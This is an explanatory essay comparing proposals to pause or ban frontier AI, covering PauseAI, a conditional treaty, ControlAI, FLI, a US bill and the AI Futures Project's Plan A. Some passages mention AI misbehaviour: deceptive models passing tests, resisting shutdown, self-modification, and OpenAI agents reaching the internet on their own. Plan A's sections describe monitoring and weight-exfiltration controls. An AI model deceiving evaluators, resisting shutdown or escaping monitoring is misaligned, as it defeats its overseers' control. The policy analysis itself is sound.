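The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risk, wants governments to agree in advance on what would make them pause. Its director, Otto Barten, and PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, started from similar concerns and once wrote an article together about the existential risk from AI. The Observatory's plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, builds on "if-then commitments", which take effect if developers or testers find a specified dangerous ability in an AI system. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*, according to the Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*.

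Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the plan in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and evaluate every model above it, at intervals during development and at the end. If they found an unacceptable risk from loss of control or misuse, governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes could also require a safety case, in which the developer presents evidence that the risk is below a stated number. For example, the US nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

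PauseAI's plan forbids a large training run until the developer can guarantee that it is safe, while the conditional treaty allows the run unless an evaluation goes badly. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, so the plans would differ little if the institutes were very demanding, and a lot if they treated a lack of evidence of danger as good enough.

A conditional treaty is probably easier to sign, since a government that considers the danger remote would not expect to have to stop. The difficulty comes later, if the institutes find an unacceptable risk and governments have to stop their most capable project just when it looks most valuable. Under an immediate pause, countries would stop earlier, when they have less to give up but also less evidence that they need to stop.

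Sudden jumps in capability are especially a problem for the conditional treaty. The Observatory warns that another breakthrough like the transformer might lead to human-level general AI within a few months of training, and concludes that the rules must exist beforehand. But if the institutes test a model every three months, a jump just after one test could leave a dangerous system running for nearly three months, and a deceptive model might also pass the next test. PauseAI wants evaluations before deployment but says they are not enough on their own.

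### How a pause could go wrong

PauseAI has published its own list of ways a pause could backfire, and considers pausing too late the most likely failure.

Another objection is that a pause could lead to a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ends. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who notes that the computing power available for a given price doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the whole improvement immediately, perhaps causing the fast takeoff that the pause was meant to prevent. PauseAI proposes pausing relevant hardware improvements too, and not resuming until developers can build even the more powerful systems safely.

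Hardware may be a smaller part of the problem than algorithms. At Belrose's rate, hardware would improve fourfold in five years, whereas algorithms would improve more than 200-fold if they kept improving threefold each year. PauseAI supports restricting algorithms too but admits that software is harder to trace than chips.

A pause might also deprive alignment researchers of the systems they need to study. PauseAI would let the agency approve some larger training runs for researchers to learn from, but only if the safety of those runs could be assured. This is somewhat circular, because researchers may need the larger system to find out how to make it safe. If they get stuck, PauseAI suggests using other technologies to try to increase human intelligence, which could take a very long time.

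Secret projects are another worry, but PauseAI thinks they would be hard to hide. It expects that big companies could build human-level general AI at least a decade before non-state groups could secretly gather the resources to do so. That estimate looks optimistic if algorithms keep improving at their recent rate.

PauseAI also expects politicians to compromise. It describes the effects of its lobbying as "vaguely directional" and admits that a national pause, or a poorly enforced international one, might be worse than none if it let less careful developers take the lead. It responds by stating its demands clearly and consistently, though it cannot control what legislators do with them.

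### Protest as a route to a treaty

PauseAI's leaders think policy experts have already made a good case to politicians, but that politicians lack a reason to act on it. They say that at a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to supply that support by organising voters, and leaves most of the policy drafting to groups such as MIRI and ControlAI. The leaders expect an opportunity to come suddenly, probably after an alarming event, and want a movement ready to use it. They describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and say they would support a better one if it appeared.

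In case a treaty proves too slow, PauseAI also seeks a pause through the industry's suppliers. Its *Theory of Change* argues that the whole industry would have to stop if any one of Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped supplying it. In December 2025 PauseAI protested in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to cut off companies developing superintelligence.

The movement is small but growing. Between 2023 and mid-2026 it spent under $600,000. By then it had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. An organiser with PauseAI UK counted about 20 people who regularly helped behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up. A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, and about 300 marched in London in February 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at a London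 rally on 21 November at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds.

Some of that growth probably owes more to outside events than to organising. According to the Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), the heads of large AI companies publicly warned about superintelligence in mid-September, and PauseAI then held one of the first rallies of its kind in Germany, in Berlin. PauseAI's leaders expect a movement to grow this way, but it makes their own contribution hard to measure.

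Their influence on policy is also hard to establish. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI to conditionally restrict development above certain capability levels. PauseAI credits the conference with prompting the idea, which is closer to the Observatory's conditional treaty than to PauseAI's own proposal.

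### The Freeze AI walkout

A broader coalition took up a similar demand in the autumn. On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 American cities and college campuses joined a walkout to "Freeze AI Now". Its organiser, Irreplaceable, was two months old. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and push for federal legislation. Only about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

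Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes AI researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone, and accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. Its partners include National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race, but not PauseAI. Organisers of the Boston walkout expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

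People can demand a freeze without sharing PauseAI's scenario or having any view on timelines or alignment. If Congress protected workers and restricted data centres, some of the walkout's supporters could reasonably be satisfied. PauseAI would still want a pause, because neither measure would make superintelligence safe.

The same mixture exists inside PauseAI. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the leaders' account of their strategy, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The February march in London drew equal numbers from PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and PauseAI UK considered it a success in coalition building. PauseAI has also used fears about jobs to introduce people to the risk of catastrophe. But its leaders want to keep their distance from general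 anti-AI sentiment, which they think could distract the movement from its purpose.

There is also a practical reason to be cautious about the walkout's demand. Irreplaceable asks for a national freeze, but PauseAI's leaders now say they would never ask for a unilateral pause. The February 2025 proposal, however, urged individual countries to act at once. If Congress granted this demand without an international agreement, the result would be one of the compromises that PauseAI fears could be worse than no pause.

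## ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute: a ban on superintelligence

PauseAI would stop every general-purpose training run above a certain size until the developer could guarantee that it was safe. A ban on superintelligence is narrower because it outlaws only superintelligence and, usually, systems with the abilities that lead to it. A company could still train a very large model to answer customers in forty languages, as long as the model didn't acquire any forbidden abilities.

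ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The ban might not last longer than a pause, because PauseAI accepts that its pause might never end and the Future of Life Institute has named two conditions for lifting its ban.

### ControlAI's four measures

ControlAI used to work on a wider range of problems. It criticized the draft EU AI Act and campaigned against deepfakes, according to its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). In October 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, a step-by-step plan for getting through the development of superintelligence safely. The plan is based on the claim that nobody knows how to control something more intelligent than people. It would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, then set up international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing, and later develop powerful AI that stays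 under human control.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes four measures that any country could adopt now. The first is a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence. A company that set out to build a better programming assistant but ended up with superintelligence might not violate this ban, and the other three measures help close that gap. Countries would prohibit dangerous abilities and precursors of superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden abilities. They would also need a licence to develop advanced AI.

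The harder alignment is, the more development the required demonstration would stop. If tests reliably predict how a model will behave, developers can provide the demonstration and continue. Otherwise, no developer could honestly provide it for a system that might have a forbidden ability, and ControlAI's ban would stop nearly as much frontier development as MIRI's halt.

ControlAI wants individual countries to pass these laws first and then build pressure for a treaty. MIRI's draft agreement instead has the United States and China stop together. ControlAI's approach is easier to start, since any parliament can go first, but the first countries gain little safety from it. For instance, a British ban would apply to Google DeepMind's work in London, but the company could move that work to California.

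### Why the ban covers automated research

Banning automated AI research makes the most sense to someone who expects a fast takeoff. If a laboratory's AI researchers needed four months to build their first successor, and each successor needed half as long to build the next, the second would arrive after six months, the third after seven, and every later one during the eighth month. Under a law that forbade only superintelligence, inspectors might have a few weeks between a system that was still legal and one they could no longer switch off, whereas a ban on automated research would let them act before the first successor existed.

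Real progress would be less regular, since experiments and retraining take time. If each generation took two years, inspectors could study every new system before its successor appeared, and a ban on superintelligence itself might be enough.

ControlAI evidently believes that automated research leads towards superintelligence, since it calls such research a precursor. That term doesn't indicate how fast ControlAI expects the process to be, so its belief in a fast takeoff is partly inferred. It warns of what could happen if superintelligence arrives "in the next few years" but doesn't predict that it will. The case for the ban on hacking doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is, because an AI that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous even if its successors improve slowly.

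*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes a milder approach that would let automated research continue under safeguards. Developers would have to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after AI takes over much of that work. They would also need tools to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs, and would have to tell their governments quickly about anything potentially catastrophic. The warnings these safeguards provide are useful if people have time to respond. In the imaginary laboratory, a government that heard about the first successor in month four and took three months to react would already be facing the third successor.

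A ban on automated research also has to specify how much automation it forbids, because companies have already automated some of the work. If lawmakers forbid only systems that run the whole research process, they might act too late. If they also forbid systems that write most of the code, they would outlaw tools that companies already rely on.

### The campaign in Parliament

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises existing plans as partial, secretive, slow and undemocratic. ControlAI proposes instead to tell lawmakers, civil servants and journalists directly about the risk of extinction, and ask them to take a position on its policies. ControlAI first tried this with British lawmakers. In less than three months, more than 20 of them, from several parties, publicly supported the campaign. By ControlAI's count, that was over a third of those it had briefed.

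Those figures imply about 60 briefings. They come from ControlAI and describe lawmakers who were willing to meet a campaign group, so the rest of Parliament would probably be harder to convince. Some of the supporters may also have agreed with ControlAI before the meeting. Estimating the effect of the briefings would require comparing these lawmakers with similar ones whom ControlAI had not yet met. ControlAI's later total of 279 lawmakers briefed shows the scale of its outreach but is little evidence that the briefings changed lawmakers' positions.

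The campaign has since moved on to legislation. An amendment in the House of Commons in March 2026 dealt with the emergency shutdown of AI, and in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would fully ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

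The bill would create criminal offences to enforce the ban, with penalties that could include large fines or imprisonment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would also restrict precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban. Sobel argued for the bill on national security grounds, telling Parliament that superintelligence would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

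Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly 5 percent of the two houses, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, so for now the bill is mainly useful as a specific text that lawmakers can endorse.

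### The Future of Life Institute's reasons

The Future of Life Institute wants a similar ban, but for a wider set of reasons. In October 2025 it organised the public statement that MIRI's draft treaty is meant to implement. The statement's proposed ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

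Someone worried only about misalignment would need just the scientific condition. If researchers agreed that they could control superintelligence, but most people still didn't want it, the ban would remain. PauseAI has a similar safeguard, which lets governments veto the deployment of superhuman systems even if they are safe.

The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree, or whether public buy-in would require a referendum or just a favourable poll. By any of these measures, the two conditions look far from being met in the United States. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

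Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, goes further than the statement. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; current version March 2025), he opposes developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that is about as capable as people at most mental work, so Aguirre would stop development earlier.

The essay's ban applies only to systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was highly capable but could only play Go. Aguirre calls permitted systems like these "Tool AI" and says that those with two of the three properties would need careful management. Keep the Future Human does not treat every tool as safe, and it compares the difference between tools and AGI to that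 between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

Aguirre describes the kind of AI the ban would cover as an uncontrollable "rival or replacement" for people. A replacement could do a great deal of harm even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. A company with an obedient superintelligence could dismiss most of its staff, outcompete every rival and perhaps become too powerful for any government to regulate. Solving alignment would make that outcome easier to achieve, so even readers who are optimistic about alignment have reason to support a ban if they share the institute's concerns about concentrated power and human agency.

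The Future of Life Institute (2025) raised these concerns in smaller requests too. In its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it asked the Secretary of Labor to track AI's potential to replace workers in each state, and it asked for a whistleblower programme covering signs that developers were losing control of AI. Neither measure would stop superintelligence, but a group that wants a ban can use the information they produce to argue for one.

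*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, addresses the broader theme of keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The coalition's breadth is politically valuable, but it is poor evidence that the signatories have the same scenario in mind. A teachers' union, for example, has good reason to sign even if its members think superintelligence is a century away.

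In September 2026 the institute called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. This demand depends on takeoff speed for the same reason as ControlAI's ban on automated research. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna had planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

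### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to ban superintelligence, which they introduced on 23 September. Their reasons are close to the Future of Life Institute's. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, warns that AI is escaping its developers' control and that "AI oligarchs" are deciding humanity's future. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those commitments.

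*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

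The summary's phrase "match or exceed" covers much more than superintelligence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the phrase would arguably have banned a product already on sale. The bill's own wording is narrower and covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

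The bill combines its permanent ban with a temporary pause. Work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once, and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

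Ending the pause this way makes its length depend more on administration than on progress in safety research. A Congress that disliked the department could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department's staff. A department under pressure from industry could end the pause by issuing weak rules, even if no one knew how to align the next generation of models.

**Enforcement.** The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

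Abroad, the U.S. government would pursue international agreements and use measures such as export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He also said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the worry that Chinese developers would keep going.

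Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration on keeping humans in charge, praised the bill's sponsors. But it did not endorse the ban, and its chief executive asked for "a more measured approach".

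The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States would keep its lead. Sanders renewed his call for a ban on the Senate floor after the November midterms, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

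### Can a law define superintelligence in advance?

Nobody has built superintelligence, so a legislature banning it has to define it without an example. A developer needs to know before a training run whether the result will be legal, and a court may later have to decide whether it was.

Some definitions are based on what a system could do to people. The British bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. The second part of the Sanders and Casar definition is similar, as is the definition in MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

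*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that regulation has to act before harm occurs, so a ban can't usefully define what it forbids by the catastrophe it might cause. This is slightly unfair to these texts, because they refer to a system's abilities and would apply before it used them. But proving that a system has such an ability is nearly as difficult. Inspectors couldn't safely test directly whether an AI could overthrow a government, so they would have to look for simpler abilities, such as hacking or resisting shutdown. The law might as well name those instead.

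Comparing AI with human performance is easier to test but also easier to manipulate. A model that beats people at 60 of the 100 tasks on an official list would be illegal because it exceeds human performance at most of them. If the department added 30 tasks that involve seeing and handling objects, and the model failed them all, it would beat people at only 46 percent of the list and become legal. A developer could get the same result by deliberately making the model worse at poetry and chess. A system that was superhuman only at hacking and AI research would also be legal, although it might be the most dangerous of all.

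The lawyer's essay recommends clear thresholds and bans on concrete precursors, which it credits for the success of nuclear treaties. The Sanders and Casar bill partly does this with a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. Current chatbots sometimes deceive their users, so a literal ban on AI that can deceive would apply to most of the industry, while a duty to watch for deception might not block any systems.

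The American ban on assault weapons dealt with a vague category by listing particular models and features. This gave courts something definite to apply, but manufacturers responded by selling similar guns without those features. AI developers could get around a fixed list of abilities in the same way. A list that regulators can update would work better, as would a licensing system that requires developers to prove that a model is permitted.

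The objection is therefore strong against a law that only bans superintelligence. It is much weaker against the proposals from ControlAI and from Sanders and Casar, which would rely mostly on licensing and precursor rules. But those rules also make the ban broader than it first appears. Automated research and hacking ability overlap with the programming skills that companies sell, so the ban's breadth would depend heavily on how strictly a regulator drew the line.

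Even a well-defined limit is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had gotten onto the internet on their own. In the hypothetical laboratory, the third successor would need about that long to build the fourth.

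## AI Futures Project: a verified slowdown

Like ControlAI, the AI Futures Project wants to stop AI from rapidly building its own successors. But it would let companies keep developing AI under close observation, and it expects them to build superintelligence eventually. Its platform grew out of *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in 2025. In the story, a race to automate AI research ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including the US vice president, JD Vance. According to *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, but its median estimate was later.

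The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, describes what the project thinks governments should do. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team was still correcting the text in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

The project calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare explains as testing a policy by outlining in detail how it might work in practice. Apart from the main recommendations, the story is mostly a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. The United States is an exception: the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. The story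 can therefore help show whether the plan would work with American support, but it doesn't predict whether the United States would support it.

### The five plans

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the next president has five broad options.

| Plan | What the United States does | Main problem, in the project's view |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed and lets AI improve itself | Nobody has time to learn to control the new systems |
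| C | Adds safeguards, but only as far as its lead over China allows | A few months are probably too short to solve alignment |
| B | Follows Plan C and also sabotages Chinese AI | Alignment still gets too little time, and conflict with China escalates |
| S | Joins an international shutdown of AI progress | The agreement probably collapses, and the race resumes |
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly | Regulators may approve a dangerous system by mistake |

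In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo ranks the dangers these plans have to address. Loss of control comes first, followed by concentration of power, a world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Plans B, C and D do badly on the first three. A country about to get superintelligence would frighten its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons, and whoever commanded the AI might no longer need the consent of voters or soldiers. Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of, though he prefers it only slightly to Plan S.

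### How Plan A would work

The deal begins in 2029 with a stopgap in which the United States and China declare where their AI chips are and companies stop training new models for about six months. During that time, engineers refit existing data centres so that they can serve customers but not do large training runs. Kokotajlo says governments could start without new technology by sending inspectors to unplug the chips and check by touch that they are cold. Unplugging the chips would also cut off customers, so he wants companies to develop monitoring devices in advance. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and that monitoring would then add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

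To verify the slowdown, inspectors track new chips and trace older ones, much as they would under MIRI's draft agreement. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret Chinese project using the rest would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who thinks a secret project could defeat the deal should be even more worried about having no deal. The monitored chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 65 to 1, so if a secret project could build superintelligence in two years, the companies racing today could probably do it in months. This is a good reply to supporters of a race, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold. Kokotajlo himself expects a secret project to take many of its ideas from the monitored projects.

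**Research transparency.** Data centres that train models publish live logs of their activity, including the models' designs, the training methods and the values that developers try to instil. Scientists anywhere could use the logs to study alignment methods, and voters could find out if a company was training its chatbot to favour a candidate. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies keep the weights secret so that terrorists can't remove a model's safeguards.

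*Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main mechanism for deciding what the agreement forbids. Each country regulates its own companies and complains about whatever alarms it elsewhere; there is no global regulator. If a Chinese company began work on AI that learned continuously on the job, its competitors would see the logs and could explain the danger to regulators. If the Chinese regulator approved the work anyway, the United States might threaten tariffs. Kokotajlo thinks ordinary auditors would be much weaker, because a company visited monthly could do as it liked between visits. Some of his co-authors thought auditing would probably be enough.

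Published methods spread AI more widely by letting companies in other countries catch up. A six-month lead could be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself, but it matters much less when progress is gradual. In the scenario, the United States gives up its advantage in algorithms but keeps the one in computing power.

**Reversibility.** Companies keep building data centres under Plan A, so a race that resumed later would go faster. Kokotajlo suggests that if superintelligence was a year away when the deal began in 2029, it might be only a month away if the deal collapsed in 2033. Each country could therefore disable the other's new chips, for example by withholding a code the chips need to keep running. As a cruder safeguard, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that either country could seize the other's chips without attacking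 its home territory.

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that governments would carry out this threat, because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and by then its economy would depend on them. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might be too afraid to act if the danger was uncertain. He calls Davidson's alternative, which limits new computing power and allows more progress in algorithms, "very reasonable".

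In this scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. Governments then stop companies from making it any more capable until researchers have solved alignment, however long that takes. Change is slower than it would be without government limits, but still fast. By 2032 or 2033 the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year, and a few years later only 8 percent of Americans have jobs and everyone receives a share of the proceeds from AI.

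### The forecasts behind the plan

Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. As support, the AI Futures Project reports that extrapolating three different trends gives similar dates for the earlier Automated Coder milestone: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The project also finds that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

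The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs themselves and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their dates also move a good deal. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder changed from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

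Without a deal, they expect a fast takeoff. On the story's default path, superintelligence follows two months after AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task.

Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions, but that researchers could probably solve alignment if they had enough time. He thinks humans working alone would probably need more than a decade, while a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might need a few years.

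The project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

The plan's deal starts in 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks it as likely as not that AI research will be fully automated before then. He now wishes the scenario had started with domestic American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to do the same.

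His most ambitious near-term suggestion is to limit leading AI companies to using 20 percent of their computing power for research and training, down from perhaps half today. He guesses that this 60 percent cut in computing power for research would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The project's other immediate requests are for incremental measures, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring more AI experts into government.

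### Why the project doesn't ask for a halt

The AI Futures Project and MIRI have fairly similar beliefs about timelines and takeoff, and both want the United States and China to lead an agreement with inspections. But MIRI would stop development at or below the current frontier, while the AI Futures Project would continue until AI systems match top human experts and then use those systems to solve alignment.

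Plan A does not assume that these systems are trustworthy at first. Companies would run them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies would monitor everything the models did, and testers would train AI to evade this monitoring so that engineers could strengthen it. Researchers would then change the training and study the models' internal workings until the models were honest in ordinary conditions. Nobody could yet guarantee honesty in unfamiliar conditions, so the models' main job would be to find alignment methods reliable enough for superintelligence.

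The project is clearly more optimistic than MIRI about using AI for this work. Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that AI can be both capable enough to do it and safe enough to use. Kokotajlo relies on the number of AI systems doing research to make up for their limited ability, but if people could not tell that these systems were hiding their goals, adding more of them would only produce more untrustworthy research.

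The groups also disagree about how long a treaty can last. The project says people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to be stable and think more capable AI would help little with safety. It suspects that even a well-designed halt could collapse within about a decade. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years.

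Small differences in an agreement's annual risk of collapse matter a lot over long periods. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. With a 1 percent annual risk, the chance of lasting thirty years is 74 percent. Kokotajlo says he might switch to advocating a halt if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

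MIRI's team considered destroying existing chips to make a collapse less dangerous. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested also destroying the factories and machines that make new ones. One of the plan's authors replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage if few other chips existed. The project's preference for a slowdown evidently isn't strong.

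### Open research and cheaper algorithms

Another commenter objected that Plan A's openness could defeat its purpose. If researchers keep sharing ideas, one of them may publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres would then do little. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it. The commenter would allow only researchers with security clearances to learn about advanced methods, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar.

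A member of the project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It might also fail to keep the peace, since American and Chinese officials who both knew of a very efficient algorithm could each run it in secret. A comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs needing far less computing power than the frontier have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason to expect more of them.

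Openness might even slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery it must share immediately. But being first is still valuable, and the chance to publish attracts good researchers. By one commenter's account, Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, found this objection compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Regulators may struggle to do this. A critic in the same discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training technique. In this scenario, the American agency's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they understand the technique, companies elsewhere have copied it. The critic thinks such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most half.

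Under Plan A, regulators would have help from AI assistants and from companies eager to report their competitors. Even so, Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous system. The growth in computing power makes such mistakes more harmful, since companies could run a dangerous new algorithm on far more chips than exist today. The objection therefore shows that publishing research cannot replace restricting it, though it does not show that research should be secret.

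### Whether rivals would accept it

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't want a deal now, because they take loss of control lightly and expect to win in the long run. He can imagine them changing their minds if more incidents like the OpenAI agents' break-ins frighten them, or if they conclude that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. In the second case, Plan A would be a good deal for them, since it would give them American algorithms and prevent the United States from racing ahead.

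The United States would be giving up more, and Kokotajlo guesses that it is less likely than China to want a deal. He replies to American security officials that China is probably stealing the algorithms already, and that negotiators could ask for a larger advantage in computing power in return. He also argues that anyone who wants America to win because it is a democracy should worry about a president or chief executive who controls superintelligence. That concern gives most Americans a reason to support the deal, but not the few people who expect to be in control, and the project expects the leading AI companies to oppose it strongly.

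The project has tested some of this in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most of the games start a few months before AI research is automated. The players sometimes agree on a global shutdown, but usually too late. About ten games started with an informal US–China agreement to try something like Plan A, and their results were much better on average. Those games provide little evidence about whether real governments would agree, because the organisers assumed an agreement from the start.

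Even an agreement in principle could fail over missing chips. If smugglers have brought thousands of chips into China without the government's knowledge, Chinese officials cannot account for them, and American officials may assume the chips are being used in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them.

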